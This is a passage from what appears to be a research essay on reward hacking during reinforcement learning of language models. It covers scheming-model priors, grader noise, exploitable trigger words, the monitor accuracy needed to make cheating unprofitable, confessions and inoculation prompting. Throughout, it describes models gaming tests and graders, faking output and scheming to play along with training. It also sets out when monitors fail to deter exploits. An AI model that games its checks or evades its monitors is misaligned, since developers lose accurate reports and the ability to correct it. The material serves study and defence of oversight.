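4. Each then takes at most a million parameters on average, or one millionth of the model.

Even that overstates how many parameters a schemer saves, because a schemer has to understand honesty too. Once a model has the concept, it only needs a pointer to it as a goal. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion. Fifty binary digits are enough to give each concept its own label. At one parameter per digit, pointing to an average concept therefore takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest, which is one twenty-billionth of the model.

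Carlsmith makes a similar estimate for speed. He imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If a schemer needs ten of them to work out that it should play along with training, that reasoning takes up 0.1% of its computation. He thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs the benefit of saving 0.0001% of the parameters, but that both effects could easily be too small to distinguish from noise if training has much slack.

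The same reasoning suggests only a small bias between an intended-goal model and a signal-exploiting one. Both need to understand what developers want and what graders reward, and neither concept is obviously harder to specify as a goal. The signal-exploiting model might spend extra computation checking whether what developers want differs from what graders reward. If that reduced its reward by 0.1%, an average reward advantage of 0.01 would be about ten times as large as the reduction.

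### Do 50 parameters mean odds of 2^50?

If simplicity matters only by freeing up parameters to earn reward, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion is negligible. But in many mathematical theories of simplicity, each extra binary digit in a description halves its prior probability, so a description 50 digits shorter is favored by about a million billion to 1. The break-even gap would then be 0.035 at *β* = 0.001 and 1.7 at *β* = 0.05, which is more than the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1. A difference of a million digits would give a break-even gap of almost 700 even at *β* = 0.001.

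The same estimate can therefore mean that simplicity hardly matters or that almost nothing else does. Carlsmith doesn't convert parameters into odds, and there are good reasons not to. Nobody knows whether an optimiser becomes half as likely to select a model for each extra digit in its description. A parameter may not correspond to one digit, and the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Carlsmith also notes that very strong selection for simplicity might produce a model that tries to maximise hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal, even if training had nothing to do with hydrogen. He is sceptical of such predictions.

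Reinforcement learning also starts from a trained network, in which some changes are much easier to make than the length of their description suggests. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) encodes the change that training made to a 4-billion-parameter model in 3,984 numbers. Even if each number took only one bit, halving the odds for every bit would reduce them by a factor of 2³⁹⁸⁴, yet training found this change.

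Sampling is a better way to measure the odds of a behaviour. In the controlled experiments, models tried many of the exploits at rates between one in a hundred and one in several thousand, equivalent to a preference of about 7 to 12 bits against them. Sampling works less well for goals, since two models with different goals can write the same code.

### At most one bit per episode

A pass-or-fail reward has only two possible values, so it provides at most one bit of information per episode. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this limit to calculate how much a model can learn from its rewards during a training run. In one of the company's experiments, a model attempted each of about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times, so its rewards provided at most about 320,000 bits. R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes provided at most 5.3 million bits.

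Singling out one possibility among 2^50 equally likely ones takes at least 50 yes-or-no answers. If only 1% of episodes distinguish the intended goal from the exploiting one, and each of those gives one answer, this takes at least 5,000 episodes, or about a thousandth of R1-Zero's training. Carlsmith makes a similar argument with an invented ratio of 2^100 schemers to every non-schemer. If each update can halve the possibilities, 100 updates overcome the ratio, and he has heard that a very large run may involve more than a million updates.

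These figures are best cases, because a reward carries a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. If only the exploit passes and the model tries it once in 10,000 attempts, an episode carries about 0.0015 bits on average, and 50 bits take at least 34,000 episodes. Long tasks also provide less information per token. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that agents working on the hardest tasks get less than one bit per million tokens they generate. But 100 billion tokens of such training would provide up to 100,000 bits.

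*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning achieves so much with so few bits because they all concern success at the task, whereas most of the information in pretraining concerns the next word. In this account, reinforcement learning works when the required behavior is only a few bits away from what the model already does. The same applies to exploits, since the bits from a flawed grader are just as well targeted at what it rewards.

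A preference of 50 bits therefore won't survive for lack of information, but it might survive because the model so rarely tries the exploit. If the preference means that the model tries the exploit once in 2^50 attempts, the expected number of tries in 5.3 million episodes is about 5 × 10^-9, so there will almost certainly be none for reward to reinforce. This barrier is absent if the preference concerns only which goal lies behind behaviour that the model already shows.

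### Does a head start from pretraining last?

A strong bias towards intended behaviour would most plausibly come from what developers teach the model before reinforcement learning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that character is honest and conscientious, it might rarely special-case a faulty test.

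Several experiments suggest that the effects of early training persist through later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how the pretraining text discussed AI, then trained every model on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Models pretrained on positive accounts of AI remained more aligned than the others. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) taught values from the start of pretraining, then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models became less aligned, but those taught values from the start were still more aligned than the others.

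The chemistry training raised the success rate of attempts to talk the models into harmful answers from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and values taught early gave no clear protection against this. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

Neither experiment continued training with reinforcement learning, so neither tested a reward for acting against the values. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach beneficial traits, then tried to undo them with harmful fine-tuning. Scores on a set of alignment questions fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model without the earlier training. So reinforcement learning can entrench good behaviour when the reward favours it. But the harmful fine-tuning trained the model to imitate bad examples, which may work differently from a long reinforcement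 learning run with a flawed grader.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that a model that had learned compassion towards animals in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, lost some of it in later training. Training on helpfulness weakened it more than training on code did.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) comes closer to the question, because it applied reinforcement learning to models that had already been through character training. The traits it tested included a preference for certain cheeses and one for American options. After reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, with no reward against either preference, the models chose the cheeses 90.0% to 99.7% of the time and the American option 18.8% to 89.0% of the time, depending on the training. After ordinary reinforcement learning on code, they chose the American option 59.5% of the time in one version and 77.0% in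 another.

A preference can therefore fade without any reward gap, which the break-even formula doesn't capture because it treats the starting odds as fixed. A preference of 59.5% has odds of only about 1.5 to 1, which at *β* = 0.05 would offset a gap of 0.02. Nobody can yet predict which values will hold, as the cheese preferences did, and which will drift. The same experiments give some reassurance about broader effects. On a test of lying, models that had earned reward for hacking lied about as often as models trained on ordinary code, and egregious misbehaviour outside the training tasks stayed at or below 0.5%.

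*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that erosion will become more serious as reinforcement learning grows to use as much compute as pretraining, because the character will have more opportunity to drift. *RL creates split personas* instead predicts that enough reinforcement learning will teach a model to adopt whichever persona earns the most reward in each context. The honest assistant could survive in ordinary conversation while a test-gaming persona replaces it in coding environments.

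That second argument is conceptual, with no new experiments, but it fits fairly well with Qi and colleagues' reward-seeking model, which seemed well behaved when it had no grader to satisfy. The break-even formula also applies to each prompt separately, so overall odds of a million to 1 in favour of honest work offer little protection on an impossible task where the model already cheats one time in ten.

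The size of the reward gap a head start can offset depends on how rare the head start makes the exploit. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer raises the break-even gap only modestly. But if training in values reduces the exploit's starting rate to 1 in 100 million and holds it there, a run as long as R1-Zero's has only about a 5% chance of containing even one exploit attempt that reward could reinforce.

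## How accurate must oversight be for the gap to stop mattering?

Inductive biases can offset a reward gap without removing it. Better oversight can shrink the gap, or reverse it so that honest work earns more. The accuracy required depends heavily on whether the grader errs at random or makes the same mistake whenever an output has a certain property.

### Random mistakes and Youden's index

Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. The first figure is its true-positive rate and the second is its false-positive rate. Youden's index is the difference between them:

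*J* = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

This grader has a *J* of 0.7. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1, a coin toss has 0, and a grader that passes wrong work more often than correct work has a negative *J*.

If the mistakes are random, a correct program earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2, so *J* is also the average reward gap in favour of correct work. Rad and colleagues used this gap in their law of motion and found that only its sign determines the direction of training. Whenever *J* is positive, correct work spreads, and noise only slows it down. With a *J* of 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

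To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps. They checked each program with a test suite, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

| *J* | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs rejected | New problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
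| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The evidence that noise *only* slows learning is weaker, because every noisy run finished below the clean one and training stopped too early to show whether they would catch up. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this. With a KL penalty, their equations predict that the noisy runs would never fully catch up.

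The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 differ because false positives did more damage than false negatives. Group normalisation may explain this, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When 13% of attempts are correct, that standard deviation is about 0.19 for the grader that rejects 70% of correct work and 0.44 for the grader that passes 70% of wrong work. Dividing *J* by each gives 1.6 and 0.7, so in large groups the second grader pushes the model towards correct work less than half as hard.

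As long as *J* is positive, random grading mistakes never make it worthwhile to submit wrong work on purpose. A model that does so earns an average reward equal to the false-positive rate, and an honest model that solves a share *s* of its tasks earns *s* × *J* more. But random rejections can widen an existing gap. Suppose a loophole always passes and honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, so the gap is 0.1. If the grader rejects 10% of correct honest work, honest attempts earn 0.81 on average and the gap nearly doubles to 0.19.

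### How much noise is too much?

Researchers disagree about how much noise training can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) estimate the limit at 15%, although their revised results show fairly small losses up to 30%. Lv and colleagues (2025), whose work is summarised in *Checking the Checkers*, put it at about 40%. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that noise does serious harm, and found no safe level.

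| Study | Task | What the grader got wrong | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Python exercises | Every verdict in 20% of groups | Under 1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Python exercises | Every verdict in 30% of groups | About 2 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Python exercises | 10% of verdicts, attempt by attempt or test by test | About 4 |
| Lv and colleagues | Mathematics | Verdicts on 40% of questions | About 4 |
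| Zhu and Kang | Mathematics | The answer key for 10% of questions | 1.5 |
| Zhu and Kang | Mathematics | The answer key for every question | 9.8 |
| Zhu and Kang | Database queries | The answer key for 62% of questions | 5.7 to 12.1 |

Plesner and colleagues saw the mildest effects when they flipped the verdicts on all attempts at a question together, which is an unusually gentle kind of noise. Flipping a whole group of attempts exactly reverses the comparison between them. If this happens to 20% of groups, they cancel out another 20%, and the average training update keeps 60% of its normal strength. If every attempt in a group failed, flipping the verdicts makes them all pass, and the model still learns nothing from that group.

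Flipping verdicts on single attempts can do more harm. If all eight attempts in a group fail but one is marked as a pass by mistake, it counts as the group's only success, so normalisation gives it the largest possible push. This is probably part of why a 10% error rate did more harm when the errors fell on single attempts.

At low error rates, the studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues tested their models on only 90 problems, and their 95% interval for the effect of flipping 20% of groups runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The 1.5-point loss that Zhu and Kang found with 10% of the answers wrong is well within that range.

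How much error training can tolerate also depends on the model. When Lv and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 40% of questions, which reduces *J* to 0.2, their Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% after clean training. A Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%, although *J* was higher, at 0.4. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that the model would learn more slowly, not collapse.

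Zhu and Kang introduced a different kind of error by replacing correct answers in the key with wrong answers that the untrained model had produced. A wrong answer in the key causes the same grading error every time the question comes up, so extra attempts don't average it out. It also rewards an answer the model already tends to give. When every answer in the key was wrong, the model earned 149% more reward during training than it did with a correct key.

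Zhu and Kang also found a flaw in earlier, more reassuring results. Shao and colleagues had trained a model on supposedly wrong answers with little loss in performance, but at least 16% of those answers were correct. The database queries are more realistic because people made the errors while writing the data set. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples by hand, and all five models they trained did better on the corrected version.

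All these studies measure how well a model learns the task, not whether it learns to exploit the grader. A wrong answer key, like the unrelated leaks in Zhang's Python exercises, offers little to exploit. A grading mistake that the same trick can trigger on every question is much more dangerous.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic grading errors on the same task. The models added and subtracted decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training lasted up to 500 steps of 256 attempts each. Some graders made random mistakes, and others passed any output that contained a particular word, even if the answer was wrong.

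The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved on its first attempt. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

| Grader's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
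| Passes any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A grader that passed half of all wrong answers did little damage, but models trained with a grader that passed any answer containing the word "python" lost the ability to do the task. The second grader made few mistakes at first because the models rarely used the word. Its error rate rose as they learned to use it.

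Youden's index (*J*) would have given no warning. The "python" grader never rejects a correct answer, so its true-positive rate is 1 and *J* can't fall below zero. *J* was close to 1 at the start. Rad and colleagues' result doesn't apply here because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

Rewarding a word also changed how the models answered. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but models rewarded for "python" wrote code that they couldn't run and then made up its output. The reward for "python" therefore strengthened a method that gave wrong answers.

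A grader with a smaller error can do more harm than one with a larger error. When a grader accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, accuracy rose and then levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the correct answer. The new grader accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the models learned to aim to one side of the correct answer.

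Systematic rejections were much less harmful. When the grader rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the models learned to avoid the mark and finished with nearly the same accuracy as after clean training. When it rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic. Such rejections still reward unintended behaviour that avoids them, and that behaviour can be harmful, as with the faulty leap-year test.

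### Which triggers lead to collapse?

A trigger's effect depended largely on how often it appeared before training and how well outputs containing it scored under a perfect grader, compared with other attempts at the same question. Egashira and colleagues call this relative score the conditional advantage. It is positive if the trigger tends to accompany correct work and negative if it tends to accompany wrong work.

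They trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs at the start. These four show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

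"Reason step by" comes from the task's instructions, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. "To the result" is a normal part of explaining a sum, so the model used it while still doing the arithmetic. Nearly every output passed, so correct answers earned little extra reward and the model's accuracy stopped improving.

The trigger phrase "Let me verify" faded away even though the grader always rewarded it, probably because the model was learning to answer correctly at the same time. Rewarding correct answers strengthens the phrases that usually accompany them and weakens the others. As the model gets better at arithmetic, the trigger also adds less reward, because more answers would pass without it. A trigger that starts rare and usually accompanies wrong work can therefore lose most of its advantage before it spreads.

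A flaw in the grader has no effect if the model never writes the word that triggers it. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, and it learned about as well as it did with a perfect grader. A faulty grader that ruins training for one model can therefore be harmless for another.

### A trigger that works only some of the time

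A grader doesn't have to catch every exploit. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a grader that rewarded the trigger only some of the time. When the grader rewarded it every time, training collapsed. When it did so 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger, and they learned almost as fast as with a perfect grader.

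The rewards help explain this. If the trigger works half the time, a wrong answer that contains it earns 0.5 on average. Honest attempts earn less at first, when only about a fifth are correct, but they earn more once the model solves more than half the problems. If the trigger works 80% of the time, honest attempts earn more only once more than 80% of them are correct, and if it always works, they can never earn more.

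At 80%, correct answers also earn more than wrong ones among outputs that already contain the trigger. A correct answer always passes and a wrong one passes four times in five, which leaves a gap of 0.2. At 100%, both always pass, so the gap is zero. The gap at 80% may be why Qwen's accuracy first fell and then began to recover after about 100 steps.

The researchers also used a perfect grader for some steps and the faulty one for the rest. For the triggers that had made accuracy level off, a perfect grader on every tenth step was mostly enough to let accuracy keep rising, though with a delay. With the trigger "python", training still collapsed, only a little more slowly. Using the perfect grader on every second step prevented the collapse. These results fit the same comparison, since a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.9 on average when the perfect grader is used on every tenth step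 and 0.5 when it is used on every second step.

In most of these runs, the trigger still spread until nearly every output contained it. Adding the trigger doesn't lower the reward when the answer is right, and it earns reward from the faulty grader when the answer is wrong. Once every output has the trigger, the faulty grader passes everything, so the model learns only from the steps with the perfect grader. Occasional accurate grading can therefore protect a model's ability without removing the habit of exploiting the faulty grader.

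A developer with a costly but reliable grader, such as a panel of experts, might afford to use it on a tenth of the steps but not on half. The experiments used one artificial task and triggers the researchers chose, so those fractions won't apply directly to other training. The general pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### The break-even accuracy of a monitor

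Developers can also keep a flawed grader and add a monitor, a second system that looks for cheating and deducts reward when it finds some. Wong and colleagues tested this on programming problems with the same loophole and rewards as most of Deng and colleagues' runs. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests, which it could replace with its own, and 0.5 points for code that compiled. The monitor deducted 3 points from any attempt it flagged.

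Suppose the monitor has accuracy *a* and its mistakes are random. It flags an exploit with probability *a* and an honest attempt with probability 1 − *a*. If the code always compiles and honest attempts solve a share *s* of the problems, the expected rewards are

exploiting: 3.5 − 3*a*

trying honestly: 0.5 + 3*s* − 3(1 − *a*)

Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when cheating began to take over. With a 90% accurate monitor, exploiting earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8, and trying honestly earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25. These match the figures that Wong and colleagues give. Setting the two expressions equal gives the break-even accuracy:

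*a* = 1 − *s*/2

At a solve rate of 35%, this is 82.5%.

| Monitor | Reward for exploiting | Reward for trying honestly | Exploit's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.55 | 1.95 |
| 50% accurate | 2.0 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 70% accurate | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 82.5% accurate | 1.025 | 1.025 | 0 |
| 90% accurate | 0.8 | 1.25 | −0.45 |

A monitor that guesses at random lowers the reward for both strategies by the same amount, so exploiting keeps its full advantage. A monitor that is 70% accurate removes more than half of that advantage, but exploiting still earns more.

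Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were 90%, 70% and 50% accurate by randomly flipping the true labels, and ran each experiment with ten seeds. More accurate simulated monitors led to less cheating and better programming after training, as the formula predicts. But three levels of accuracy are too few to locate the break-even point precisely, and none were tested between 70% and 90%, where 82.5% falls. Real monitors whose errors followed a pattern gave less protection than equally accurate simulated monitors, whose errors were random.

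The formula becomes more general if the monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate can vary separately. Honest work then earns more when

(detection rate − false-alarm rate) × penalty > (1 − *s*) × reward for passing

The difference in brackets is Youden's index for the monitor, and the right-hand side is the reward gap without a monitor. A positive index is enough when random noise is the only problem, but here the index must be large enough for the expected penalty to cancel the gap. At a solve rate of 35%, with a penalty equal to the reward for passing, the index must exceed 0.65.

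A large Qwen model, one of the monitors that Wong and colleagues used, fell just short of the requirement. On a sample of attempts before training, it caught only 67.3% of exploits and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest attempts, so its index was 0.64. Its accuracy was 85.7%, above the break-even accuracy of 82.5%, mainly because most of the sample was honest and the monitor rarely flagged honest attempts. In most training runs with this monitor, the model being trained still learned to cheat.

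The penalty matters as much as the index. If the penalty is only half the reward for passing, the index would have to exceed 1.3, which is impossible, so the exploit would still earn more even with a perfect monitor. If the penalty is twice the reward, an index of 0.325 is enough. Lighter penalties did fail to stop the cheating in Wong and colleagues' runs. Heavier ones suppressed it better, but with a double-weight penalty that rose with the monitor's score, 40% of the runs ended with models that returned only wrong programs.

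### Why no single accuracy figure is enough

Two graders can have the same accuracy even though only one favours a signal-exploiting model. Suppose both are 99% accurate. The first makes its mistakes at random and has a *J* of about 0.98, so a model gains nothing by submitting wrong work. The second makes all its mistakes on a loophole that appears in 1% of episodes, and work that uses the loophole always passes. If honest attempts at those tasks usually fail, the reward gap *d* there is close to 1, and a model that recognises the loophole needs only a few successes for its advantage to be distinguishable from chance.

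The accuracy needed also varies from task to task. With Wong and colleagues' rewards, honest work and exploiting earn the same reward when the monitor is 55% accurate on a problem that honest attempts solve 90% of the time, or 100% accurate on a problem that they never solve. An average solve rate can hide this variation. If a model solves half of its problems 70% of the time and never solves the rest, its average is 35% and the break-even accuracy appears to be 82.5%. But on the problems it never solves, even a 90% accurate monitor leaves exploiting with a reward of 0.8 and honest work with 0.2, so a model that can tell which problems those are still has a reason to cheat on them.

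The required accuracy also changes during training. Break-even accuracy falls from 90% when honest attempts succeed 20% of the time to 82.5% when they succeed 35% of the time. Improvement at the task therefore makes the requirement easier to meet, as long as the monitor stays equally accurate.

A monitor often becomes less accurate during training, because the model produces different outputs from the ones on which the developers tested the monitor. Wong and colleagues compared four AI judges that had scored similarly before training, and the more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a grader without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Even if that grader passed every correct answer, its *J* (the share of wrong answers it rejects minus the share of correct answers it rejects) would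 be 0.68 for the weak model and 0.17 for the strong one.

Measuring a grader's accuracy before training can still rule out one that is too inaccurate to use. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* summarises, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the model worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But to estimate whether exploiting still earns more reward than honest attempts, a developer would need the detection and false-alarm rates on the model's current outputs, measured separately for the tasks where honest attempts fail. They would also need to know whether the missed exploits have something in common, because a model can learn to repeat whatever they share.

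## What else shrinks the advantage?

Better graders and monitors shrink the reward gap by making exploits earn less. Developers can also keep a flawed grader and make honest work earn more, most simply by setting easier tasks.

### Easier tasks

Wong and colleagues tried this with their coding problems, where a model could replace the tests with its own. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the standard problems and 49% of a same-sized set with easier problems mixed in.

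Without a monitor, exploits came to outnumber correct answers in all ten runs on the hard set but in only six of ten on the easier set, where this also happened about 70 steps later on average. The evidence for the delay is stronger than the evidence for the drop from 100% to 60%, since chance alone would produce a drop this large about one time in eleven.

The per-episode gap, about 2.4 points on the hard set and 1.5 on the easier one, explains the direction of both results. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of rewards for honest work gives 2.0 and 1.0, so after group normalisation the push towards the exploit is roughly half as strong on the easier set.

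Wong and colleagues extended their runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes in how often the models cheated. More cheating might have been expected, because the exploit still earns more than honest work on that set, and a weaker push should only delay exploitation. One possible reason for the small change is that the models kept getting better at the problems, which narrowed the reward gap further. Another is the KL penalty that these runs used.

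Easier tasks may also make a model less likely to try an exploit. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studied models working on coding tasks with contradictory tests, and tracked a pattern of internal activity that indicates a task is going badly. This signal rose before models cheated, and differed detectably from its level in other attempts about five turns before the cheating. If the signal helps cause the cheating, easier tasks reduce the starting rate *p0* as well as the gap *d*, because the model gets stuck less often.

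Among Wong and colleagues' runs that ended in cheating, models trained on the easier set scored about 4 points higher on the same test problems, so easier tasks don't always mean less learning. In the biography task, however, easier tasks slightly weakened one of the monitored set-ups. A developer who needs hard tasks can still choose when they appear, as Deng and colleagues did with SimHack.

### Paying the model to report a flaw

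The intended-goal assistant's warning about the faulty leap-year test earns no reward, but a developer could reward it. The blog post *RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment* proposes showing the model its score before the training update and letting it submit a bug report instead of its answer. If a separate check confirms the report is valid, the model earns more than it would have from the exploit, and the developers fix the flaw. The model loses reward for an invalid report.

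How much more it has to earn depends on the check. Suppose the exploit earns *e* on average, the check accepts a valid report with probability *a*, an accepted report earns *r*, and a rejected one costs *c*. Reporting earns more than exploiting when

*a* × *r* − (1 − *a*) × *c* > *e*

If the exploit always earns 1 and the check accepts 80% of valid reports, *r* must exceed 1.25 when rejected reports earn 0, and 1.375 when they earn −0.5. A reward 10% above the exploit's would be too small in either case.

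A large reward for reporting flawed tasks creates its own loophole, because the model can falsely report sound ones. Suppose honest attempts solve a task 10% of the time. If an accepted report earns 1.25 and a rejected one carries no penalty, false reports earn more than honest work once the check accepts over 8% of them. If an accepted report earns 1.375 and a rejected one loses 0.5, that threshold rises to 32%. The penalty is worth having, since it raises the required reward only a little.

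Commenters on the post worry that a model would learn to fool whatever judges its reports. One suggests checking more objectively by giving the reported exploit to a weaker model and seeing whether that model's reward goes up. Applying the reward for reporting to the whole episode would also reinforce the search for loopholes, so the same commenter would apply it only to what the model writes after finishing the task.

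Even a large enough reward for reports doesn't immediately make training discourage the exploit. If a group of eight attempts contains one report rewarded 1.25, one exploit rewarded 1 and six failures rewarded 0, the average is 0.28, and training strengthens both the report and the exploit. Training starts to weaken the exploit only when reports are common enough to lift the average above 1. Telling the model about the reward for reports could prompt the first ones, provided the model believes it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* recommends that developers describe rewards truthfully so that models learn to trust the descriptions.

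The post reports no experiments, but OpenAI has tested a related method called confessions. After its main answer, the model writes a second output that OpenAI rewards only for honesty. If the model confesses to cheating in the main answer, it still keeps the reward for that answer.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty could earn more reward in the confession even though cheating earns more in the task itself. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating earns more. But if lying in the confession also works 50% of the time, an honest confession earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time. Getting an honest confession accepted should be much easier than solving the problem, because the model can show how it cheated.

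In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak judge to grade a model's main answers and its confessions. The task required sentences of specified lengths, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge got worse at spotting failures in the main answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. Across OpenAI's tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess about 4.4% of the time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*.

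Confessions don't change *f* or *d* for the exploit itself, since cheating earns as much as before. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the method reports misbehaviour without preventing it. Its main use against the reward gap is indirect, because it can show developers that a grader is broken so that they can repair it.

### Changing what the developers ask for

The line about 1900 is an exploit only because the user wants a correct calendar. Suppose the training prompt told the assistant to make every test pass, even a wrong one. The intended-goal model would then add the line too, both models would earn full reward, and the episode would no longer count towards *f*. The test would still be faulty and the line would earn the same reward, but training would no longer favour a model that ignores its instructions over one that follows them. Once the developers removed that instruction, a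 model that follows instructions should go back to writing correct calendars.

This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in 2025 for models that learn by imitating examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

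Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This fits the mathematics of imitation, in which the push on a behaviour's logit is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model already produces the behaviour. If the instruction raises *p* from 1% to 90%, 1 − *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and the push becomes about a tenth as large.

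Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, likewise found that instructions that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. They trained a small Qwen model on programs that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. But the wording mattered a lot. In a test of flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

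Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because the instruction also affects what the model tries. The instruction can make the model use the exploit more often at the start, so cheating spreads sooner during training. When Khalifa and colleagues added an inoculating sentence to their number game, two models cheated in nearly 100% of training attempts, but almost never cheated after the sentence was removed.

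Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests to see whether cheating spreads into other kinds of misbehaviour. Inoculated models still learned to cheat, but on tests of broader misbehaviour, such as blackmail and framing a colleague, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in other models.

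They also tried giving the model the same message in advance, through about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, but it learned to cheat faster and became more misaligned than models with no inoculation. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without inoculation. At least in this experiment, permission worked only when it was in the training prompt.

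Recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids encouraging the model to cheat. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes it as generating answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training on them under one that permits it. In the leap-year task, the assistant would be told not to special-case any test, then trained as if it had been told to "make every test pass". Exploits stay rare because the first prompt discourages them, and any that still occur look like obedience to the second. Anthropic credits Azarbal and colleagues with showing that changing prompts during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking.

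Inoculation can leave the behaviour in the model, where a prompt similar to the training instruction can trigger it. Africa and Holmes trained models on harmful advice using a strong version of the method. When a user typed the training instruction or something close to it, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned in the informative comparisons. Replacing the instruction with a new token that users can't type reduced this to at most 8%, but did not prevent flattery or harassment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that even some harmless system prompts brought misbehaviour back in inoculated GPT-4.1 models.

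The developer also has to know roughly what to permit. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* found that complex traits can require detailed instructions, a serious limitation when nobody has noticed the loophole yet. In *Vili Kohonen's Shortform*, Kohonen argues that developers should use inoculation to stop bad lessons from spreading, not to prevent reward hacking itself, and most of the evidence supports this. Khalifa and colleagues' result is more encouraging, but it comes from a single game with known tricks. Africa and Holmes report that inoculation has given only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, though Anthropic has used it in high-risk parts of training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

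### Choosing which models to keep

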